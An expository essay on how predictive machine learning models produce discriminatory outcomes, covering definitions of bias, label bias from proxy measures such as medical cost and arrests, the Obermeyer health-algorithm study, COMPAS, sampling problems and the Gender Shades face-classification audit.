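# How machine learning comes to make discriminatory predictions: data, generalisation and the limits of what a model can know

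## What a predictive model infers, and what "bias" means

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from recorded cases instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. Banks use such rules to assess loan applications, hospitals to diagnose patients, and welfare agencies to decide which families a social worker should visit (Fazelpour and Danks, *Algorithmic bias*, 2021). Some of these systems treat certain social groups worse than others. For example, an Amazon recruiting tool penalised women, and police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a face recognition system misidentified him (Abeba Birhane, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

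Discrimination, as the term is used here, concerns particular social categories. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, ties it to those that have been used in the past as grounds for unjustified and systematically bad treatment. United States law protects categories including race, sex, religion and disability.

A lender cannot observe in advance whether an applicant will default, so it has to infer this from records about other people. That inference can rest on bad evidence or on a bad rule. Much of the subject therefore belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the justification of beliefs.

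### From past borrowers to one applicant

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether a new applicant, Ana, would repay a loan. Whether she would repay is the target. The bank has a training sample made up of files on past borrowers. Each file contains features, which are recorded properties such as income and credit history, and a label that records the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). A learning algorithm uses this sample to produce a model, a function that takes a person's features and returns a score between 0 and 1. This is called supervised learning because every training example includes a label. The bank enters Ana's features, gets a score of 0.6, and refuses the loan if that score is above a threshold it set in advance.

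The score is easiest to understand as a frequency. *Classification* describes the ideal score as a statistical lookup table, in which Ana's score is the share of defaulters among people whose features exactly match hers. This is written r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X stands for the features and Y for the outcome. No bank can fill in the whole table. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 combinations, so a bank with 50,000 past loans has no cases for at least 95 per cent of them.

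The algorithm fills the gaps by assuming that the rule has some manageable form, for instance a weighted sum of the features, and adjusting the weights until the model's outputs come close to the labels. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) gives the most common measure of closeness, which is the sum of the squared differences between output and label across all past cases. Ana's score therefore depends partly on borrowers who resemble her and partly on the form that somebody assumed for the rule.

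The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the bank. Let p be the probability that an applicant defaults, L the bank's loss from a default, and G its loss from turning away someone who would have repaid. Refusal is cheaper on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, or equivalently when p is greater than G/(G + L). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half. If a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, the threshold is one fifth. The bank refuses Ana either way, but an applicant who scores 0.3 gets the loan when the threshold is one half and is refused when it is one fifth.

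Four inferences lie between the world and the refusal:

- **World to record.** Someone turns events in people's lives into entries in a file.
- **Record to sample.** The bank treats the files it happens to hold as representative of the people it will meet.
- **Sample to rule.** The algorithm picks one rule out of the many that would fit those files.
- **Rule to individual.** The bank applies a summary of many people to Ana.

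Any of these links can fail while the others hold. An early failure is also hard to detect later in the chain, because the algorithm has only the files to work from. Later sections examine the links one by one.

The set-up also assumes that predicting an outcome does not alter it, which *Classification* identifies as a major assumption. It often fails. For example, a university that predicts a student will drop out may respond with help that keeps the student enrolled.

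### Counting the errors

To see how often the model is wrong, and about whom, the bank needs to compare the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose that, as a trial, it scores 1,000 applicants and lends to all of them, because otherwise it would never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. For simplicity, assume the model gives each applicant one of two scores, and the bank flags anyone who scores above one half.

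| Score | Prediction | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Flagged as a defaulter | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| 0.1 | Not flagged | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| | All applicants | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent. A "positive" is a prediction that the outcome will occur, even if the outcome is bad. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged (80 of the 800 who repaid, or 10 per cent). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are missed (80 of the 200 who defaulted, or 40 per cent). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (120 of 200, or 60 per cent).

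The denominators are easy to mix up. The model flagged 80 people in this table who repaid. They make up 10 per cent of those who repaid and 40 per cent of those flagged, and only the 10 per cent is the false positive rate. It describes a creditworthy applicant's risk of being flagged, whereas a loan officer reviewing a flagged application will care more about the positive predictive value. Overall accuracy shows neither of these measures. The model is right about 840 people in 1,000, but a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 800.

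Scores are calibrated if, among the people who receive a score of r, a fraction r have the outcome. The scores in the table are calibrated because 60 per cent of the people at 0.6 defaulted, and 10 per cent of those at 0.1. But scores that are calibrated overall can still be miscalibrated for each group. Suppose the 200 people at 0.6 were 100 women, of whom 45 defaulted, and 100 men, of whom 75 did. The total is still 120, but the score overstates the women's risk and understates the men's. Calibration within groups rules this out by requiring scores to be calibrated for each group separately.

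A statistics lecture from Carnegie Mellon University defines a weaker condition, under which people with the same score must have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. If 40 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men with a score of 0.6 defaulted, the score would meet that condition but overstate their risk by half. A tool can do well across groups on one of these measures and badly on another, which drove the public dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending.

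### What people mean by "bias"

To a statistician, an estimate is biased when it misses in a consistent direction. Variance is the scatter that comes from having drawn one sample rather than another. Accepting a little bias can be worthwhile if it reduces variance. If the bank holds records on only a dozen self-employed borrowers, it may do better to pull its estimate for them towards the average for all borrowers than to rely on those twelve cases alone. The estimate is then slightly biased, but much less likely to be far off. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, trace this trade-off to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues, and caution that only some biases help and that one chosen without reason can introduce more error than it removes.

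Inductive bias is a different sense of the word, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used in 1980 for whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the training cases. Hellström and colleagues explain that infinitely many functions fit any set of files perfectly, and that most of them are useless because they only memorise the files. A learner with no preference among these functions could repeat the past cases but could not make a prediction about Ana. Every working model therefore has an inductive bias, so calling a model biased in this sense is not a criticism.

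In newspapers and courtrooms, "bias" means unfair treatment. Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996), in *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*, reserve the word for this sense. They call a technology biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, which excludes one-off injustices and regular errors that have no unfair result.

In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly looks for what the different uses of the word share. He describes bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. Typically, the standard is a symmetry, a requirement to treat like cases alike. A biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, and an admissions office is biased if it treats equally qualified applicants differently because of their race. Waters and Honenberger apply this idea to AI, defining bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the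 context. They prefer this to the looser definition "deviation from a standard", which would make every crime a bias because every crime deviates from the law.

An asymmetry may be harmless. Hospital records that show more prostate cancer in men than in women reflect a real difference, and nobody should correct them. Waters and Honenberger hold that an asymmetry can be objectionable for three reasons: it makes some part of the system misrepresent what it is meant to represent, it leads to an unfair distribution between people, or it breaks a valid ideal of procedure, such as the rules of logic or probability. More than one of these can apply at once. For example, a model of shoppers trained on unrepresentative data about women misrepresents women, and it is also unfair because it serves them worse than men.

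Philosophers disagree about Kelly's account. The review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always penalises the attacker when the defender is at fault, whichever team is attacking. He systematically departs from the rules, yet he seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly had conceded that such examples, including regular mistakes in long division, are in tension with his view. He answers that he is sharpening a useful concept, which may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reviewer thinks it differs too much for that defence to work. Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025) objects to positing any non-pejorative sense of "bias", and Kelly replied in *In Defense of Bias* in December 2025.

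The definition of bias matters less for machine learning than it may seem, because we can ask whether a model is inaccurate, unfair or badly reasoned whichever definition we use. The referee example is still a useful warning. A model that overstates every applicant's risk by ten points has a systematic error, but that does not by itself show that the model is more unfair to one group than another.

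Birhane's entry reports a different complaint, made by Black feminist scholars and others, that the term "algorithmic bias" is too abstract for what may be plain racism or misogyny, and that it makes the harm look like an accident for which nobody is responsible.

### How bias gets in

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed the classification that most later work starts from, in the 1990s and with ordinary software in mind. It sorts biases by origin. Friedman and colleagues summarise it:

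- **Pre-existing bias** comes from institutions and attitudes that are there before the technology. One study found designers unknowingly writing educational software that suited boys better than girls.
- **Technical bias** comes from design. Computerised punch-card voting depended on long written instructions, and less educated voters more often spoiled their ballots.
- **Emergent bias** appears only in use, often when the users change. American teaching software that rewards competition puts pupils from a more cooperative culture at a disadvantage.

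Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, apply the scheme to machine learning. They think the field has concentrated on pre-existing bias in training data and neglected the other kinds. They treat emergent bias as feedback. For example, a police department sends patrols where past arrests were frequent, the patrols make more arrests there, and those arrests are added to the data. They treat technical bias as a problem of epistemology. Friedman had described one source of it as the attempt to fit human affairs to a computer by putting numbers on qualities and dividing continuous things into separate categories. Dobbe and colleagues argue that each such step needs a justification, and often a value judgement too. They find four places where this need arises, which correspond closely to the steps the bank went through.

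One is measurement. When Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a simple "like", it changed what its system could represent about a viewer's taste. A bank that records employment as either "stable" or "unstable" makes a similar choice. Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, analyse such choices using the theory of measurement, which treats a measurement as a mapping from relations among things to relations among numbers. Laying two rods side by side justifies recording one as longer. Star ratings justify only an order. Nothing fixes how much better four stars are than three, so averaging the ratings is strictly a mistake. With traits such as intelligence, the mapping itself is open to dispute. Deng and Varzi borrow the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's phrase "every feature is a model". A column of test results headed "intelligence" already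 contains a theory of what intelligence is, and the learning algorithm uses the column as if it were fact.

Labels raise the same difficulty, but more is at stake because the label defines what counts as a right answer. Dobbe and colleagues give the example of arrest records used as a stand-in for crimes. They class this as technical bias, though it could also be called pre-existing bias, since police habits predate the software. The categories overlap, and it seems more useful to ask whether the record is good evidence for what the user wants to know, and equally good for every group.

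Then there is modelling, the choice of features and of the family of rules that the algorithm may search. Dobbe and colleagues compare it to compression, because a model reduces a complicated phenomenon to a limited set of numbers and loses some information. Deng and Varzi illustrate a deeper difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green when observed before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both generalisations equally well, yet they give different predictions for the next emerald found after that date. Similarly, the bank's files fit "short job histories go with default" and "short job histories go with default until next January and with repayment from then on" equally well. The data cannot settle which generalisation to use, so the choice needs some other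 basis, and Deng and Varzi take the usual one to be a preference for simplicity.

They argue that this preference for simple rules can produce unfair ones. One of their cases is a classifier that identified criminals from portrait photographs with high accuracy but, according to a rebuttal, was detecting whether people frowned. That example is convincing because a simple pattern fitted the sample but had no bearing on the question. Their hiring example is less convincing. They write that an algorithm trained on twenty years of sexist hiring would settle on the simplest explanation, that women perform worse. But such records show who got hired, and "this firm hired fewer women" is both simple and true. The false conclusion comes from treating hiring as a measure of performance. This is a fault in the label, and changing how strongly the learner favours simple rules would not fix it.

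Optimisation bias, as Dobbe and colleagues call it, comes from the choice of which errors to reduce. Deng and Varzi add a point about abstraction, the programmer's habit of building parts that work anywhere, regardless of their surroundings. A requirement such as "equal false positive rates" looks like such a part, but the same formula has different moral meanings in different uses. In hiring, a false positive is an unsuitable person who gets a job and may soon lose it, while in sentencing it may be a harmless person who stays in prison. A system made fair for one use therefore does not stay fair when another institution installs it. Fazelpour and Danks reach a similar conclusion about bias in general, that the same code can be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

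### Unfair because mistaken, unfair although accurate

Most of the failures described so far come from wrong records or rules without good grounds, and better evidence would correct them. But predictions can also be unfair when the data are perfectly measured and sampled, because the trouble lies in the world the data describe. Hellström and colleagues call this historical bias. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university where systemic racism holds back minority students. Its records will correctly show that those students succeed less often, and a model trained on them will forecast less success for the next such applicant. The forecast may be accurate, but it reflects nothing intrinsic to the applicant. If the university uses it to decide admissions, it will exclude people because of its own failing. It could instead use the same forecast to direct extra support to the students who need it.

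When data show an inequality, Waters and Honenberger recommend checking first whether the sample is skewed and then whether the entries are wrong. Their example is American data on reoffending. If the data pass both checks, the inequality is real, and one still has to ask whether it is fair and whether acting on the model would prolong it.

Ana might therefore object to her refusal on different grounds. Her file might contain another person's default, so that the prediction is based on false information. Or the model might have relied on her expression in a photograph, which would make the prediction unjustified even if she did go on to default. But suppose her file is correct, the rule is sound, and six in ten applicants like her really do default, because lenders shut their families out of affordable credit for decades. Her complaint would then be that the bank is making her bear the effects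 of an injustice. More accurate data would not answer this complaint, because the model already predicts those effects accurately.

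## Labels that stand in for what was not measured

A lender that wants to predict defaults can look up past defaults in its own books. Many other users have no record of what they want to predict. A judge setting bail cares whether a defendant will commit a crime, but police and courts hold data on arrests. A hospital wants to know how ill its patients are, but its most complete data may be their bills. In these cases the developer trains the model on a label that stands in for the target, so the model learns to predict that label.

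Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought two terms for describing this gap from the social sciences into fairness research. A "construct" is something nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. An "operationalisation" is the rule researchers use to infer a construct from things they can observe. Income is a simple operationalisation of socioeconomic status, but it understates the status of a wealthy artist with low earnings. COMPAS operationalises reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from mismatches between construct and operationalisation, which are easy to miss when people use one word for both.

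Jacobs and Wallach propose checking measurements for reliability and construct validity. A reliable measurement gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the following year, which suggests the measure was unreliable. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure, which they divide into seven aspects. Measurements should look plausible (face validity), cover the whole construct and nothing else (content validity), and agree with other measures already shown to be sound (convergent validity). They should not unintentionally track some other construct (discriminant validity). They should predict other things that go with the construct (predictive validity) and support well-founded hypotheses about it (hypothesis validity). The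 last aspect is the consequences of using them (consequential validity).

On this account, validity is a matter of degree. Arrests have poor content validity as a measure of crime because they leave out undetected crimes and include false arrests. Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools trained on arrests, since they share the same fault.

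### Equal offending, unequal records

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group commit an offence during the year, a true rate of 20 per cent. Police detect 25 per cent of the offences in A and 50 per cent of those in B, so their files show 50 offenders in A (5 per cent) and 100 in B (10 per cent). A model that fits these files perfectly rates group B as twice as risky, although the two groups offend at the same rate. This is called label bias, which means error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups.

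An auditor who tests the model on the same files will find nothing wrong. People in A have an average score of 0.05, and 5 per cent of them have a recorded offence. For B the figures are 0.10 and 10 per cent. A model that predicted exactly whose offences the police will record would have no false positives or false negatives on the files in either group, and its positive predictive value would be 100 per cent in both. Measured against actual offences, it would still miss 150 of the 200 offenders in A and 100 of the 200 in B, so even perfect accuracy on the files leaves false negative rates of 75 per cent in A and 50 per cent in B.

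More files of the same kind would not help either. The same 5 and 10 per cent would appear if 10 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B had offended and police had detected half the offences in each group. The model's ranking of the groups would then be correct. The auditor cannot tell these two situations apart without outside evidence, such as a survey in which people report their own offences.

*KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, lists three possible explanations for a clean audit result: there is no disparity, the test covered the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything. Label bias is another possible explanation, and an audit of any size can miss it.

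### Cost as a measure of illness

The best-known real case has the same structure. American health systems use commercial risk scores to select patients with complex conditions for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such scoring tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the tool's inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and data on what later happened to the patients.

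The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

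The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. The algorithm looked fair when judged by its label, cost: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were in worse health at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Because a count of conditions depends on doctors having diagnosed them, laboratory results and vital signs are an important second measure. These also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

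Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

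They made two separate calculations of what a better system would do. The first was a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, which shows the size of the disparity but is not the result of a trained model. For the second, they trained three new models on the same features, changing only the label, and looked at the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

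| Label | Black share of this group | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while human review raised it much less. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2 per cent of the patients they enrolled were Black, compared with an expected 18.3 per cent if they had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

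The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Like the health systems, the researchers assumed, without testing it, that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme.

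*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have missed the problem and endorsed cost as a reliable measure. This is plausible for a check that tests only whether cost tracks the use of care across all patients. But Jacobs and Wallach treat the comparison by race as a test of validity too. Patients of different races with the same predicted costs differed in health, which is a failure of predictive validity. The concept seems adequate, provided that evaluators apply it to each group separately.

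### Later evidence from clinical labels

Depression is a harder case than cost because no laboratory test can settle who has it. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026) used records of 644,387 adults from a network that serves American community health centres. It trained models on three labels: a diagnosis entered by the provider, a near-maximum score on a standard symptom questionnaire, and agreement between the two. Only 44.5 per cent of patients with near-maximum scores had a recorded diagnosis of depression. A recorded race of "White" was among the five most influential features in models trained on the provider's diagnosis, but not in those trained on the other two labels.

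That pattern fits earlier findings, which Tonge and Adams cite, that doctors diagnose or address mental health problems less often in Black patients than prevalence alone would explain. The evidence is only suggestive, because all three models were weak and each found about a third of the cases or fewer. In addition, 19 per cent of patients had a provider's diagnosis but only 1.3 per cent had a near-maximum score, and this difference in label frequency could itself change which features appear important.

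Underdiagnosis also affects research on disparities. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* examines how Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, uses diagnosed conditions to adjust its payments to insurers. If doctors miss more illness in minority patients, the formula predicts too little spending on them. The study acknowledges that its own estimates of disparity are probably too small for this reason.

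### Arrests and offences

Whether someone is arrested depends on police activity as well as on what the person did. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Sending patrols where past arrests were frequent can widen such a gap.

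The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* presents counting only arrests for violent crime as a way to reduce bias, because many people think these arrests depend less on how heavily police patrol a group. There is some evidence for this. Police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for a violent crime, and the racial make-up of violent offenders, as victims describe them, roughly matches that of the people arrested.

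Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested the proposal in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states reported between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56 per cent of incidents with a white offender and 42 per cent of those with a Black offender. The gap was wide for robbery (36 against 19 per cent) and narrow for murder (73 against 67) and rape (27 against 25). In these data, arrest labels therefore tend to miss a larger share of the violence by Black offenders than by white offenders, the reverse of the pattern for drugs.

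Much of the gap comes from where people live. The arrest rate for simple assault was 26 per cent in Memphis and 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Black people made up 89 per cent of the recorded offenders in Memphis, compared with 57 per cent in the Nashville area. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. A model trained on arrests from both cities would still underestimate reoffending among groups that are more common in Memphis. It would also underestimate the risk from people who commit rape, since few reported rapes lead to an arrest.

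The researchers suggest two explanations. Police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes against Black victims, and communities with reason to distrust the police may cooperate with them less. The data don't show which explanation is right. They also cover only crimes known to the police, and victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019, so the study does not give the true detection rate for any group. It does show that, even among reported violent crimes, an arrest is much better evidence of offending in some places and for some offences than others. Restricting the label to violent crime probably removes some of the distortion caused by police discretion, but these differences remain.

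When a label is faulty, the usual advice to give a model as much information as possible can also be wrong. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that developers should leave out a feature if, once the other features are taken into account, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. For example, if two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. That person may still be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will then raise the person's risk score for living there, even though living there suggests less offending among people with the same arrest record.

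### Random error and error that depends on the group

Only some mistakes in a label are unfair to a group. Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. Ruler readings scatter around the true value, so the average of many readings converges on it. Collecting more profiles from dating websites would not correct the error in the heights people report there, because both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more.

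The same distinction applies to missed offences. If police detected a quarter of offences in both A and B, regardless of who committed them, every score would be a quarter of what it should be, but the ranking of individuals and the ratio between the groups would stay correct. Detection rates that differ by group change the ratio, and the model learns the difference if it can tell the groups apart. It can do this without a column for race by using proxies, which are features that can replace a protected attribute in making predictions.

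Experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) support this account. The datasets in which label bias caused the most unfairness had strong proxies. Even when label bias against a disadvantaged group was fairly weak, leaving the group out of the training data altogether could be better for its members. The researchers set the level of label bias themselves, so the results show the effects such errors can have but not how common the errors are.

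Both kinds of error also distort an auditor's measurements of fairness criteria. Suppose a tool treats A and B identically, flagging 120 of the 200 offenders and 80 of the 800 other people in each group of 1,000. Police again detect 25 per cent of offences in A and 50 per cent in B, regardless of whom the tool flagged.

| Measure | True value in both groups | Measured in A | Measured in B |
|---|---|---|---|
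| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 17.9% | 15.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 15% | 30% |

In A, police detect only 30 of the 120 offenders whom the tool flagged, so the other 90 look like false positives. The measured false negative rate is still correct because police detect flagged and unflagged offenders equally often. An auditor would see that flags in A appear correct half as often as flags in B, and might conclude that the tool is too harsh on A. If the developer then lowered A's scores, the tool would stop treating the groups equally. Audits on biased labels can therefore report disparities that don't exist, as well as miss real ones.

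If detection were 25 per cent in both groups, the measured figures would be wrong but equal, provided the groups offended at the same rate. If 40 per cent of B offended and the tool's true error rates stayed the same, B's measured false positive rate would be 26.7 per cent, against 17.9 per cent in A. Error that does not depend on group membership can therefore still create an apparent disparity when base rates differ.

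In practice, nobody knows how the missed offenders are spread across the scores. Fogliato and colleagues (2020) calculate how far the measurements could be from the truth, given an assumed share α of people whose offences went unrecorded. If there are no false arrests, the actual positive predictive value is at least as high as the measured one, and can exceed it by at most α divided by the share of people flagged. In group A above, α is 0.15 and the tool flags 0.20 of the group, so if the measured value is 15 per cent, the actual value could be anywhere from 15 to 90 per cent.

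They applied the method to COMPAS, whose defenders had attributed the racial gaps in its error rates to different rates of reoffending. If 12 in every 100 white defendants had reoffended without being caught, their true rate would equal the recorded rate for Black defendants. In that case, the gaps would be larger under most assumptions about which white defendants these were. The calculation does not estimate hidden crime, and for simplicity it treats the records of Black defendants as complete. But it shows that equal reoffending would not necessarily make the gaps disappear.

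*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting label bias in the training data of models that outline objects in images, such as skin lesions. Annotators may draw looser or tighter outlines on some skin tones. The method trains models on part of the data, finds where their confident predictions contradict the annotators' outlines in the rest, and compares the amount and direction of disagreement between groups. Parikh and colleagues caution that the disagreements may reflect the model's own systematic errors. The method could also miss bias, because a model that has learned the annotators' bias will agree with them.

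*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returns to the health cost data and tests how learnable each label is for each group. With a sample of 1,024 patients, the test could help choose the least biased of the three labels in the earlier experiment. Somebody had already collected the better label, an advantage that many developers lack.

### If every label is a stand-in

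A label can be acceptable even though it stands in for something else, as all labels do. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes measurement error as ubiquitous and often unavoidable. A law school that wants applicants with legal ability has to rely on test scores. The number of chronic conditions is also a stand-in for health, which Obermeyer and colleagues say has no single precise measure.

A label has to be adequate for a particular purpose. Jacobs and Wallach note that measurements of constructs such as socioeconomic status are designed to capture particular aspects of a phenomenon for particular uses. Medical cost is a sensible label for an insurer planning next year's budget, but a poor one for ranking patients by need. Arrest data might work well for predicting how many cells a police force will need. The test is whether the label's errors would change the decisions the model informs,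 and whether they would do so more for some groups than for others. A high overall correlation between predictions does not rule out such differences. In the health study, predictions based on the three labels were highly correlated, yet they selected groups of patients with very different racial make-ups.

Checking a label against another measure is useful when the two are likely to go wrong for different reasons, even though every available measure is itself a stand-in. A blood pressure reading and a hospital bill are unlikely to be wrong in the same way for the same patients, so the reading is useful evidence of how well the bill reflects a patient's health. Comparing two tools trained on arrests is not an independent check, because both learn from the same kind of record. Where no measure is clearly better, as with depression, developers can train a model on each label and see which conclusions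 hold whichever label they use.

People may also disagree about the programme's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable in one respect, since the programme aimed partly to reduce spending. If that had been its only aim, the cost label might have been adequate. Someone who objected that a health programme ought to put the sickest patients first would then be disputing its purpose rather than how well anyone measured its patients.

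## Groups the data describe poorly

Even when a label measures the right thing, the data may describe some groups much worse than others. People often blame this on "unrepresentative data", a phrase that covers three different faults. The sample may not match the population. It may match the population but include too few members of a small group. Or the features may be less informative about one group than about another, however large the sample is. Collecting more of the same data helps only when the problem is too few people.

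### Samples that do not match the population

Suppose a bank wants to know how often borrowers from a minority group default. Half of them live in cities and default at a rate of 10 per cent. The other half live elsewhere and default at a rate of 30 per cent, so the true rate for the group is 20 per cent. If the bank takes files only from its city branches, it will find a rate of about 10 per cent. Taking 50,000 of these files instead of 500 would make the bank more confident in that figure without correcting the error.

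A sample with groups in the wrong proportions is often easier to fix. If women make up a tenth of the sample but half of the population, an analyst can give each woman's file more weight. The overall average will then be right, provided the women in the sample are typical of women in general. If they are not, weighting just gives unusual cases more influence. Analysts therefore need to know which members of a group got into the data, as well as how many. Loan files also lack outcomes for the applicants the bank refused.

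### Too few members of a small group

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the demand that data match the population from the demand that they contain enough examples of every group to be equally reliable for each. Data can meet the first demand but not the second. Suppose 5 per cent of a perfectly representative sample of 10,000 borrowers belong to a minority, and 20 per cent of each group default. The standard error, which measures how far an estimated rate typically falls from the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p and a group of n people. Here it is about 1.8 percentage points for the minority and 0.4 for the majority.

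| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 9,500 | 500 |
| Standard error | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Range that holds about 95% of estimates | 19.2–20.8% | 16.4–23.6% |

To estimate the minority's default rate as precisely as the majority's, the bank would need 9,500 minority borrowers, which means a representative sample of 190,000. It could use a much smaller sample if it gave up representativeness and took 5,000 people from each group. The standard error would then be about 0.6 points for both. Compared with a representative sample of 10,000, though, the standard error of the overall default rate would rise from 0.40 to 0.54 points, even after correct weighting.

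Combining traits makes groups smaller still. If half of the 500 minority borrowers are women, and a tenth of those women are over 65, the sample contains 25 older minority women, and the standard error for them is 8 points. A model could make up for the shortage by combining what it has learned about women, older people and the minority, but only if the separate patterns add up in a simple way.

### *Gender Shades*

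The best-known evidence that they may not add up is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested gender classification software that labels a face as male or female. This is a different task from matching a face to a particular person, which went wrong in the arrest of Robert Williams.

Existing test collections were poorly suited to comparing small groups. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, included 500 people, of whom about 22 (4.4 per cent) were darker-skinned women. Software that misclassified all of them and no one else would still have scored above 95 per cent.

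Buolamwini and Gebru built a benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of their parliamentarians were women and their populations differ widely in skin colour. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". In April and May 2017, they ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

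| Group | Share of benchmark | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The paper describes these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but its figures are consistent with each other only if each rate is the share of a group's faces that the software misclassified.

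Chance cannot explain the gaps. The benchmark has about 270 darker-skinned women, so the standard error on IBM's 34.7 per cent is about 3 points. Simply adding the gaps for sex and skin type, as calculated from the other three rows, would give darker-skinned women error rates of about 8 per cent for Microsoft, 6 per cent for Face++ and 19 per cent for IBM, all lower than the actual rates. An auditor who checked Face++ on men alone would have found no disadvantage for darker skin.

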